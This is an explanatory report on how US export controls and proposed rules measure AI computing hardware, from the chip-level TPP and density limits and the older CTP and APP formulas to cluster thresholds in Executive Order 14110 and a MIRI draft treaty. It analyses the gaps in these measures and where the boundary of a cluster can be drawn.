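# Cluster-level and system-level metrics for governing AI compute

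## What does a chip-level threshold measure, and what does it leave out?

Most rules for limiting or monitoring AI hardware, most notably the US export controls, rate one chip at a time. If a chip's performance passes a set number, the seller needs a license to ship it to certain countries. Such a threshold is fairly easy to apply because manufacturers publish their chips' performance. But developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so what a buyer can do also depends on how many chips they have and how well those chips work together. Cluster-level and system-level metrics are meant to measure this combined capability.

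### From a chip to a cluster

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work in training or running a neural network. Many AI chips were developed from graphics processors (GPUs), including the Nvidia H100, which has been on sale since 2022 and is now the chip that others are usually compared with. A server is a single computer, and an AI server often holds four or eight of these chips alongside ordinary processors, memory and network cards. In a data center, servers sit in racks, which are cabinets with shared power and cooling. A cluster is a set of computers networked so that they can work on one task, and it may fill a few racks or an entire building.

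The interconnect, the links that carry data between chips or machines, lets a cluster train one model. Each chip takes a share of the training data or a part of the model and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips must exchange their results before the next step can begin, and a training run repeats this many times, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers. In a typical group of four AMD MI300A chips, each chip has 384 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the other three, according to AMD's data sheet. Servers are commonly connected through network ports rated at 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes per second. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the server, and a cluster's usefulness depends on its layout as well as its size.

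### How US rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods and technology with military uses. The EAR give each type of controlled item a code, the Export Control Classification Number or ECCN. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the main number in that entry is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the formula:

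TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Each multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets by convention count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. TPP is therefore the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

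The TPP formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. An H100 runs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same at both. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Some chips can also skip zeros in the data, which inflates their advertised speed, but the formula ignores that gain. Apart from that exclusion, TPP uses the highest figure the manufacturer claims, which is a theoretical maximum.

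In October 2023, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimeters. The area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) with the non-planar transistors typical of advanced manufacturing. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the measure was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit by using more, smaller data center chips that would be just as powerful together. Because silicon area adds to the cost of making a chip, the measure also works as a rough stand-in for cost.

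The 2025 text of 3A090 combines the two measures as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) is under 4,800. An H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Its die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, is about 19.5, more than three times the density limit.

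Computers have their own entry, ECCN 4A090, but it uses the limits from the chip entry, 3A090. As worded in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections to the 2023 rule, 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components containing chips, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits" in 3A090, so one such chip is enough. A commenter had asked BIS to exclude computers with only one listed chip, but BIS refused because sellers could otherwise evade the chip control by building the chip into something bigger. However, 4A090 does not cover a computer with ten thousand chips if each stays under the limits. BIS acknowledged this in 2023 when it explained that both entries are based on the performance of a single chip, whereas the formula in an older computer entry, 4A003, describes performance across several.

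TPP also leaves out some properties of the chip itself. The original 2022 version of 3A090 included a test for how fast a chip could send and receive data. BIS told a commenter in 2023 that it was keeping this test, but the revised paragraphs contain only TPP and performance density. TPP doesn't account for memory speed either. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because their peak rates are equal, but its memory is considerably faster, which helps whenever the chip would otherwise wait for data.

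BIS has since addressed some of these omissions for one purpose, though still only with measures of a single chip. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export chips from the United States to China or Macau can get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the policy sets no ceiling on it.

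### Speed, distance and utilization

"Compute" can refer to a chip's peak rate, a cluster's peak rate or the total number of operations used to train a model, and the three are easily confused. The two rates are capacities, measured in operations per second, while training compute is a quantity, measured in operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has traveled. In the same analogy, capacity is the car's top speed.

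To get from one to the other takes two more numbers: how long the hardware runs, and its utilization, the share of peak capacity that a real workload achieves. Utilization is always below 100 percent. Chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and in a large cluster something is often broken. The relation is

training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × time

A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, it would need about 292 days to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s at the same utilization would need 29 days. A cap on capacity therefore limits the pace of training but does not by itself limit total training compute. A developer with a smaller cluster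 can reach the same total by training for longer, although a model that takes ten times as long to train may be out of date when it is finished.

One advantage of regulating capacity rather than training compute is that capacity's definition is less open to dispute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU's law also counts work such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, if it is meant to improve the model before release. A cluster's peak rate is the same regardless of which of these tasks it is used for.

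A cluster's capacity is the same whether it is training a model or answering users' requests. For a widely used system, those requests can eventually use far more operations than training did. Someone worried about how much AI a country can run, rather than which models it can train, will want to know the capacity of its clusters.

### A thousand H100s in smaller pieces

Clusters often mix several kinds of chip, so analysts compare them by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents. The simplest method is to divide a cluster's aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its chips, by the TPP of one H100. A chip with a TPP of 4,799, one point below the main limit, counts as about 0.3 of an H100, so about 3,300 such chips match the peak capacity of 1,000 H100s.

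That sum uses TPP alone, but 3A090 also depends on performance density. To stay out of 3A090 altogether, a data center chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need a performance density below 1.6. That would take about 3,000 square millimeters of advanced silicon, more than three and a half times the area of the H100's die. Less powerful chips can fall outside the rule more easily. The table applies the limits to three cases.

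| TPP of the chip | Silicon area needed to stay outside 3A090 | Chips needed to match 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 4,799 | about 3,000 mm² or more | about 3,300 |
| 2,399 | about 750 mm² or more | about 6,600 |
| 1,599 | no minimum | about 9,900 |

The chip in the middle case is quite feasible to manufacture. It would be nearly as large as an H100 but have 15 percent of the performance, so a buyer who wanted the full 1,000 H100-equivalents would pay for about six times as much silicon. Here the density test has the effect BIS wanted, which is to leave the route open but make it expensive.

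The test has no effect in the last case because it applies only at a TPP of 1,600 or more. A chip just below that line could have the same performance density as an H100 and an area of only about 82 square millimeters. About 9,900 of them would have the same peak capacity as 1,000 H100s and use the same total area of silicon. Neither the chips nor the servers built from them would be listed under 3A090 or 4A090, though other entries or end-use controls might still apply.

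The resulting cluster would almost certainly be worse than 1,000 H100s, for reasons that the sum omits. More chips need more network ports, cables and switches, and more of the traffic has to leave the server. With eight chips to a server, 1,000 H100s fill 125 servers, while 3,300 smaller chips fill 413 and 9,900 fill about 1,240. Those servers need floor space and cooling. Power use depends on the design, but if each of the 3,300 chips drew half as much power as an H100, together they would draw 65 percent more than the 1,000 H100s.

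Utilization would probably be lower as well. Suppose the H100s ran at 40 percent of their peak and the smaller chips, waiting longer on the network, ran at 30 percent. The buyer would then need 4,400 of the smaller chips, instead of 3,300, to do the same work in the same time. The actual loss depends on the links and the software, and TPP measures neither. A chip-level threshold therefore makes it harder to build a large cluster from lesser chips, but a regulator can't use it to determine how much harder, or whether anyone has built one.

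Four kinds of metric address parts of this gap. Cluster capacity is the combined peak rate of the chips in one installation, regardless of each chip's own performance. Networked capacity counts machines together only if the links between them are good enough for joint work, which requires deciding where a cluster ends. A buyer or country total adds up all the computing capacity that one company or country holds, whether or not it is connected. In November 2026, the United States took a step toward aggregate measures with a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for certain data center services, but it applies only to hardware that the chip limits already cover (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Price-performance is the computing performance obtained per dollar, for a chip or a whole cluster. It is the only one of the four that could directly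 reflect the extra servers, cables and electricity, because they add to the cost.

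## How did export controls rate whole computers before AI chips?

The United States was rating whole computers for export at least three decades before it began rating AI chips. Exporters had to calculate a single performance figure for all the processors in a machine and compare it with a limit in the regulations. From August 1991 they used a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced it in April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The controls targeted the kind of supercomputers that the US Defense and Energy Departments used for research and simulation, and both formulas favor the arithmetic that such work needs.

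### Composite Theoretical Performance

CTP expressed a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The 2001 version of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, set out the calculation in three steps.

An exporter first found the effective calculating rate, R, of each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit inside a processor. For floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large numbers, R was the number of additions or multiplications per second, whichever was higher. For whole-number arithmetic, R was normally a third of the number of additions per second.

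The exporter then adjusted R for the length of the numbers, in bits, to get the element's theoretical performance (TP):

TP = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The bracket equals 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits. A 16-bit operation therefore counted half as much as a 64-bit one, whereas under TPP it counts a quarter as much. A processor's rating was its highest result at any bit length, so one that ran twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64 was rated a third higher than its 64-bit result alone.

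The last step combined the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The first element counted in full. The coefficients C reduced the contribution of all the others, by an amount that depended on how the machine connected them. If the elements shared memory, each C was normally 0.75. If they exchanged data over channels instead, C fell as the machine grew:

| Position of the element | C |
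|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| 257th onward | 0.30 × k |

The factor k was the discount for slow links. It equaled the total data rate of the channels connected to the element, in megabytes per second, divided by 20 and capped at 1. The factor did not apply to the 2nd through 12th elements if each had a TP above 50 MTOPS.

Suppose a machine has 20 processors, each of which completes one 64-bit floating-point operation every 2 nanoseconds. Each processor then performs 500 million operations per second, so its TP is 500 MTOPS. Adding up the TPs of all 20 processors would give 10,000 MTOPS, which is above the 2001 limit of 6,500 MTOPS for computers.

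| Connection between the 20 processors | Calculation | CTP in MTOPS | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory, or channels of 20 MB/s or more | 500 + 19 × 0.75 × 500 | 7,625 | Yes |
| Channels of 10 MB/s | 500 + 11 × 0.75 × 500 + 8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 500 | 6,125 | No |
| Ordinary local area network | 500 for each machine | 500 | No |

The last row follows from a note in the regulation. Under that note, exporters were not to add up the performance of processors connected by local area networks, wide area networks or shared input/output connections. They had to add it up only if the processors shared memory or communicated through specially designed hardware.

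Unlike TPP, CTP accounted for the quality of the links between processors and the diminishing return from adding more processors. A machine with 1,000 identical processors and links fast enough to avoid any discount would be rated about 353 times as high as a single processor. But the formula's threshold for a fast link was fixed at 20 megabytes per second. The 400-gigabit network ports common in AI servers today are 2,500 times faster, so none would be discounted.

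### What ECCN 4A003 covered

ECCN 4A003, which covered digital computers, was the main entry that used these ratings. Paragraph b covered any computer whose rating exceeded the limit. Sellers could have avoided this rule by shipping a large computer as a set of smaller boards. Paragraph c therefore covered "electronic assemblies" designed or modified so that combining them could push their total rating over the limit, even if each was below it when shipped. It exempted assemblies designed for a product line whose largest configuration stayed within the limit.

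Paragraph g covered equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. It excluded passive equipment and "network access controllers", the hardware that attaches a computer to an ordinary network.

A license application had to give the rating of the system in its final configuration, including any upgrades. If a buyer owned a 69,000 MTOPS machine and wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS, the application would list the system at 209,000 MTOPS, though the true total could be lower because of the coefficients. The rating did not include the buyer's other machines.

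### Could anyone control a cluster of ordinary computers?

The network rule let buyers easily get around the limit by connecting many ordinary computers with ordinary equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* includes clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers in the term "high performance computer", but the export rules rated such a cluster as separate small machines.

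Two studies in the 1990s tried to work out where a limit could still be effective. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995) was followed by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which applied the same method. The 1998 study described three premises on which the controls rested: that important national security problems needed high-performance computers, that countries of concern had the skills to pursue those problems, and that features of the computers made control feasible. A sensible limit therefore had to be low enough to cover the machines that mattered for national security but high enough to exclude machines that anyone could get.

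The 1995 study concluded that exports of computer systems below about 7,000 MTOPS could not be effectively controlled, according to a 1998 summary by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Trying to control them would cost government and industry too much, become increasingly ineffective, and damage the credibility of export controls in general. The study also found national security programs at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 and above, so controls above the threshold still had a purpose, but there was little room to raise it.

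President Clinton announced major changes to the controls in October 1995, based largely on this study. The control threshold did not stay fixed, however. When the government released the 1998 study, the Commerce Department highlighted its finding that high-performance computing was changing at an "astounding rate".

By 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had accepted that it could not control ordinary clusters. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the growth of "commodity cluster systems", which are built from off-the-shelf parts, as one reason for reviewing the controls. BIS chose its new limit partly because Chinese clusters of this kind were already on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers. It aimed to keep controls on specialized, proprietary machines and lift them from more widely available ones.

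### Adjusted Peak Performance

BIS had other complaints about CTP. Calculating it sometimes required confidential design details, and even then experts could disagree on the answer. Cheap processors had also gained instructions for handling short numbers in video and sound, which could inflate their rating for scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once and so suit many scientific simulations.

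People had suggested replacements for CTP since 1999, from simply counting processors to formulas that included memory and interconnect bandwidth. BIS rejected them all because they either raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data than CTP did. According to its guide to APP, BIS wanted a single-number rating that was easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit. The United States and Japan proposed APP in 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, and the members adopted it unanimously.

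The formula is much shorter than its predecessor:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak number of floating-point additions and multiplications per second, in trillions, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. A chip built only for the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic common in AI has an APP of zero, whatever its TPP, because it cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

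The weights crudely account for utilization. Vector machines tended to achieve a larger share of their peak speed on the programs the government cared about. BIS described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other machines compared, and acknowledged that real systems varied widely in efficiency. APP has no equivalent of CTP's discounts for slower links or larger machines, so a processor either counts at the full weight for its class or does not count at all.

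APP kept the rule against adding up processors across ordinary networks. In the guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security interpreted this to mean that exporters did not have to combine servers linked by standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. The rating of such a cluster was that of its fastest single server, or node. If the manufacturer used its own high-performance network, all the nodes counted. The guide's worked examples show how much turned on this:

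| System | Processors | Network between nodes | APP in WT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of AMD Opteron servers | 4 per node, any number of nodes | Ethernet | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3, also with Opterons | 1,024 | Proprietary | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 1,024 | Proprietary | 16.6 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 in 20 nodes | InfiniBand and Ethernet | 0.98 |

The Opterons in the first two rows ran at the same speed, and each contributed 0.00156 WT. A buyer could connect 256 of the four-processor servers by Ethernet and match the peak capacity of the 1,024-processor Cray, but the cluster's rating would be 256 times lower because the formula counted only one server. The Cray was rated at more than twice the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT, and the cluster at less than 1 percent of it. Many programs would have run more slowly over Ethernet, but the difference in ratings was not based on the size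 of that slowdown.

The Altix's proprietary network joined 512 processors within each node, and the rating counted only the processors in one node. Counting all 20 nodes would have given 19.7 WT. Most AI clusters today use InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers, so under the guide's interpretation each cluster's APP would be that of a single server.

### How the limits rose

Regulators often had to raise the limits under both formulas because ordinary computers kept reaching the old ones. At any one time, the regulations set several limits for different purposes and groups of countries, so the figures below are not a single series.

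| Date | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS | National security control on computers |
| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | National security control on computers |
| 2001 list | 6,500 MTOPS | ECCN 4A003 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | ECCN 4A003 |
| Early 2023 | 29 WT | ECCN 4A003 |
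| March 14, 2023 | 70 WT | ECCN 4A003 |

In October 2000 the agency, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, revised the exception that allowed some computers above the limit to go to certain countries without a license. Its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributes the change to continuing technological progress. The APP limit also rose in 2016, after another Wassenaar agreement (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016).

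There is no fixed conversion between MTOPS and weighted teraflops (WT), but the later limits, set in WT, are easy to convert back to peak speeds using the weights. For non-vector processors, 0.75 WT corresponds to a peak of 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the combined peak of about 480 of the Cray XT3's processors. The 2023 limit of 70 WT corresponds to about 233 trillion operations per second.

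The 2023 increase kept the limit above the performance of large commercial servers, which were far from the entry's original targets. Servers with 32 processor sockets, which banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted for their databases, were approaching the old limit of 29 WT, and the next generation of processors would probably have taken them past it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that 70 WT should leave room for a few years' growth and predicts no change in the number of license applications.

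Changing a limit also took time. A law passed in 1997 required the president to report to Congress 60 days before raising the level for a group of countries that included China. Smaller provisions could be overlooked. One rule on handling license applications exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less. After the main control level rose to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, this exemption no longer covered any controlled computer, but BIS admitted in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked the figure.

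APP has outlived these difficulties. AMD (2026) still publishes values for its server processors so that customers can classify their machines.

### The 2022 definition of a supercomputer

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on items for use in supercomputers, in the same rule that introduced the AI chip limits. The rule included a new definition of a supercomputer, which the Bureau still uses: a computing system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or at least 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops.

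According to a note, the volume is enough for 400 racks, each 4 by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high (104 cubic feet), on 6,400 square feet of floor. The volume may include the gaps between racks and may extend over adjacent floors of a building.

Unlike CTP and APP, the EAR's definition of a supercomputer does not exclude processors on ordinary networks. The EAR define a "system" as any combination of items that operate together to perform a function. Another note says that supercomputers typically have thousands of closely coupled cores, but the definition sets no minimum speed for the links between them. It relies partly on physical closeness instead.

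Nvidia rates the H100 at up to about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would fall short. The 9,900 smaller chips that matched them would also fall short if each had a tenth of an H100's 64-bit and 32-bit speed, but about 15,000 of them would qualify. The definition can thus cover a cluster whose chips are all below the chip limits. However, it counts only 64-bit and 32-bit operations, so a very large AI cluster could avoid counting as a supercomputer if its chips supported only shorter formats.

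Spreading the machines out is a less practical way to avoid the definition. To keep any 400 racks below 100 petaflops, a builder would have to average less than 250 teraflops per rack. That is fewer than four H100s, and one standard server holds eight.

The supercomputer definition is part of an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with an item, whereas 4A003 puts computers themselves on the control list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a seller needs a license to send certain chips, computers and components if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The rule applies whether the items will be used to build, operate, install, maintain or repair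 the machine, or to make parts for it.

These items include some that would otherwise need few licenses, such as those in ECCN 4A994, which covers computers below the 4A003 limit. A server that a Chinese office could buy freely may therefore need a license if it is going into a supercomputer. No license exception applies, and BIS normally presumes denial for these destinations. It presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless they are majority-owned by a company based in Macau or an embargoed country.

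Whether a sale needs a license depends largely on what the seller knows. A company that supplies 200 servers can read their specifications from a data sheet, but it can't tell from the servers whether the buyer has several hundred more in the same building. BIS can partly address this by notifying a company that products sold to a particular customer carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in a supercomputer. The company then needs a license for the sales the notice covers, even if it had no knowledge of such a use.

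## How would a threshold on a networked cluster work, and where does a cluster end?

A buyer knows how many servers it already has, but a seller can't see the total. The US government tried to use the buyer's knowledge in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on the safety and use of AI told the Commerce Department to make owners of very large computing clusters report them. The threshold applied to the networked cluster as a whole, not to individual chips.

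### The 2023 order

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) required companies, individuals and any other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order left the final definition to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update it regularly. Until then, a cluster had to meet three conditions: its machines had to be in a single data center, be "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and together have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

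"Transitively" means that a chain of fast links is enough. If server A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between them. Without that word the test would cover almost nothing, because no server in a large cluster links directly to thousands of others, and traffic between them goes through layers of switches.

The order also required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19, so it reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered anyone who could train a reportable model in roughly a month, whether or not they had started.

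American developers had to file a report if they crossed either threshold. A company that trained a model for 58 days on a cluster half as large would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The order also called for rules requiring US cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but its interim definition of a large run required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the three conditions. A foreign customer could have stayed outside that definition by renting the smaller cluster for longer.

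### BIS's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful AI models. The rule it proposed that September, in the Federal Register (2024), would have made such reporting routine. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States.

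Each quarter, companies would have had to email BIS if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or if they planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, and they would have had 30 days to answer. After its first notification, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

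BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. Although the proposal set a threshold for clusters, the topics BIS had to ask about all concerned models, such as how a company protected them from theft and what its safety tests had found. The list was a minimum, so BIS could also have asked about the location and capacity of clusters.

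The proposal raised the link speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, specified that the 10^20 figure excluded sparsity (the speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros), and dropped the requirement that the machines share a single data center. BIS gave no reason for the last change. One plausible reason is that developers were starting to spread clusters over several buildings, which the old requirement could have excluded.

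Neither the order nor the proposal made clear whether the link speed meant the speed of one network port or the combined speed of all the ports on a server. An AI server with eight 200-gigabit-per-second ports, a common design before 400-gigabit ports became the norm, has a combined speed of 1,600 gigabits per second. It would exceed the 300-gigabit threshold only if the ports were counted together.

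President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. BIS's authority to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect data on American industry, so a later administration could in principle ask for cluster reports again without a new law.

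### How many chips is 10^20?

The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, but neither the order nor the proposal specified the bit length of those operations. Modern AI chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on the format. The table compares Nvidia's H100 with the later Blackwell chips in its GB200 systems.

| Format | H100s needed for 10^20 | Blackwell chips needed for 10^20 |
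|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 101,000 | about 40,000 |
| 8-bit | about 50,500 | about 20,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | about 10,000 |

A company with 60,000 H100s would be well below the threshold if performance were measured at 16 bits, but above it at 8 bits. The order's wording also did not exclude sparsity. At the H100's highest advertised 8-bit rate, which includes sparsity, about 25,000 chips would have been enough to reach the threshold.

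The words "for training AI" might have limited the choice to formats that developers train in. That would have helped in 2023, when most large training runs used 16-bit arithmetic, but developers have since moved toward 8-bit arithmetic and begun to train with 4-bit. A company could therefore have crossed the threshold because of a change in software, without adding hardware.

Multiplying by bit length, as TPP does, removes most of this ambiguity. A limit of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits corresponds to 1.6 billion aggregate TPP. An H100 has the same TPP at 16 and 8 bits, so 101,000 chips reach the limit either way. A GB200's Blackwell chip performs 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 10,000 trillion at 4. Its TPP is 40,000 in every case, so 40,000 chips reach the limit.

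Some ambiguity remains because not every chip doubles its speed when the bit length is halved. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra runs at about the same speed as the earlier chip at 16 and 8 bits but 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. Since TPP uses the highest result across bit lengths, the Ultra's rating rises to 60,000, and it takes only about 26,700 chips to reach 1.6 billion. For a developer who trains at 8 bits, those chips are no more powerful than the same number of the older ones.

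The multiplication also involves a judgment, because it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one regardless of how much each contributes to a finished model. But a regulator needs some way to convert between formats, and this one at least prevents a company from changing its total by choosing a different format.

A threshold set in TPP becomes outdated, as thresholds set in CTP and APP did, because each generation of chips lets smaller and cheaper installations reach the same number. This is why the order required regular updates.

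### A limit of 16 chips

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, sets a much lower limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility where the coalition could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Measured at 16-bit precision, the limit is about 6,300 times lower than the order's.

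The draft avoids the problem of bit length by defining an H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,824, which puts the limit at 253,184 aggregate TPP. It also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, and a cluster that exceeds either limit is covered. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at both limits, so they are not covered. With H200s instead, the servers would have the same TPP but about 2,260 gigabytes of memory in total, so they would be covered. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to make it harder to split a forbidden training run among many small clusters.

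The authors chose 16 by working backward from limits on training compute. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, which the authors consider realistic but optimistic, would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An undeclared cluster could therefore do a small run that needed approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

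Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own 16 H100s. But that margin is shrinking, since a single server with eight Blackwell chips already exceeds the limit. They call their numbers guesses that need more study and suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. They also concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

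The draft differs from the order in its definition of a network as well as its size limit. It counts machines as networked if they are physically co-located, if the total bandwidth between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. A builder would have to fail all three tests to escape this definition. The order required both co-location and fast links, so a builder could escape it by failing either test.

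The draft uses 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary users would not form a cluster by accident. It also adds up the bandwidth between separate servers or enclosures, so several slower ports count together.

### Two campuses joined by fiber

Suppose an AI developer owns a campus with 60,000 H100s, divided equally among three buildings. A cloud company owns an identical campus 50 kilometers away and rents 45,000 of its chips to the developer. Ten fiber-optic lines, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, connect the two campuses. The developer uses its own chips and the rented ones for a single training run.

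A regulator who wanted to apply the 10^20 threshold could draw the boundary of the cluster in at least four places.

| Boundary | Chips in the largest cluster | Peak at 16 bits | Peak at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | 20,000 | 0.20 × 10^20 | 0.40 × 10^20 |
| Same owner | 60,000 | 0.59 × 10^20 | 1.19 × 10^20 |
| Links above 300 Gbit/s | 120,000 | 1.19 × 10^20 | 2.38 × 10^20 |
| Same workload | 105,000 | 1.04 × 10^20 | 2.08 × 10^20 |

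The hardware is the same in every row, but the size of the largest cluster varies sixfold. At 16 bits, the largest cluster exceeds the threshold only under the link-speed and workload boundaries. At 8 bits, it also exceeds the threshold under the ownership boundary.

A building is the easiest boundary to check because an inspector can walk around it, but it has little to do with what the machines can do. A developer could stay below almost any limit by using more, smaller buildings and connecting them with the same cables it would have used inside one. Conversely, MIRI's draft would add together the chips of companies that rent space in the same building, even if their servers aren't connected. That error matters less for a treaty that monitors facilities than for a rule that requires each company to report its own cluster. The order's phrase "single datacenter" also left open whether a campus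 of several buildings counted as one data center or as several.

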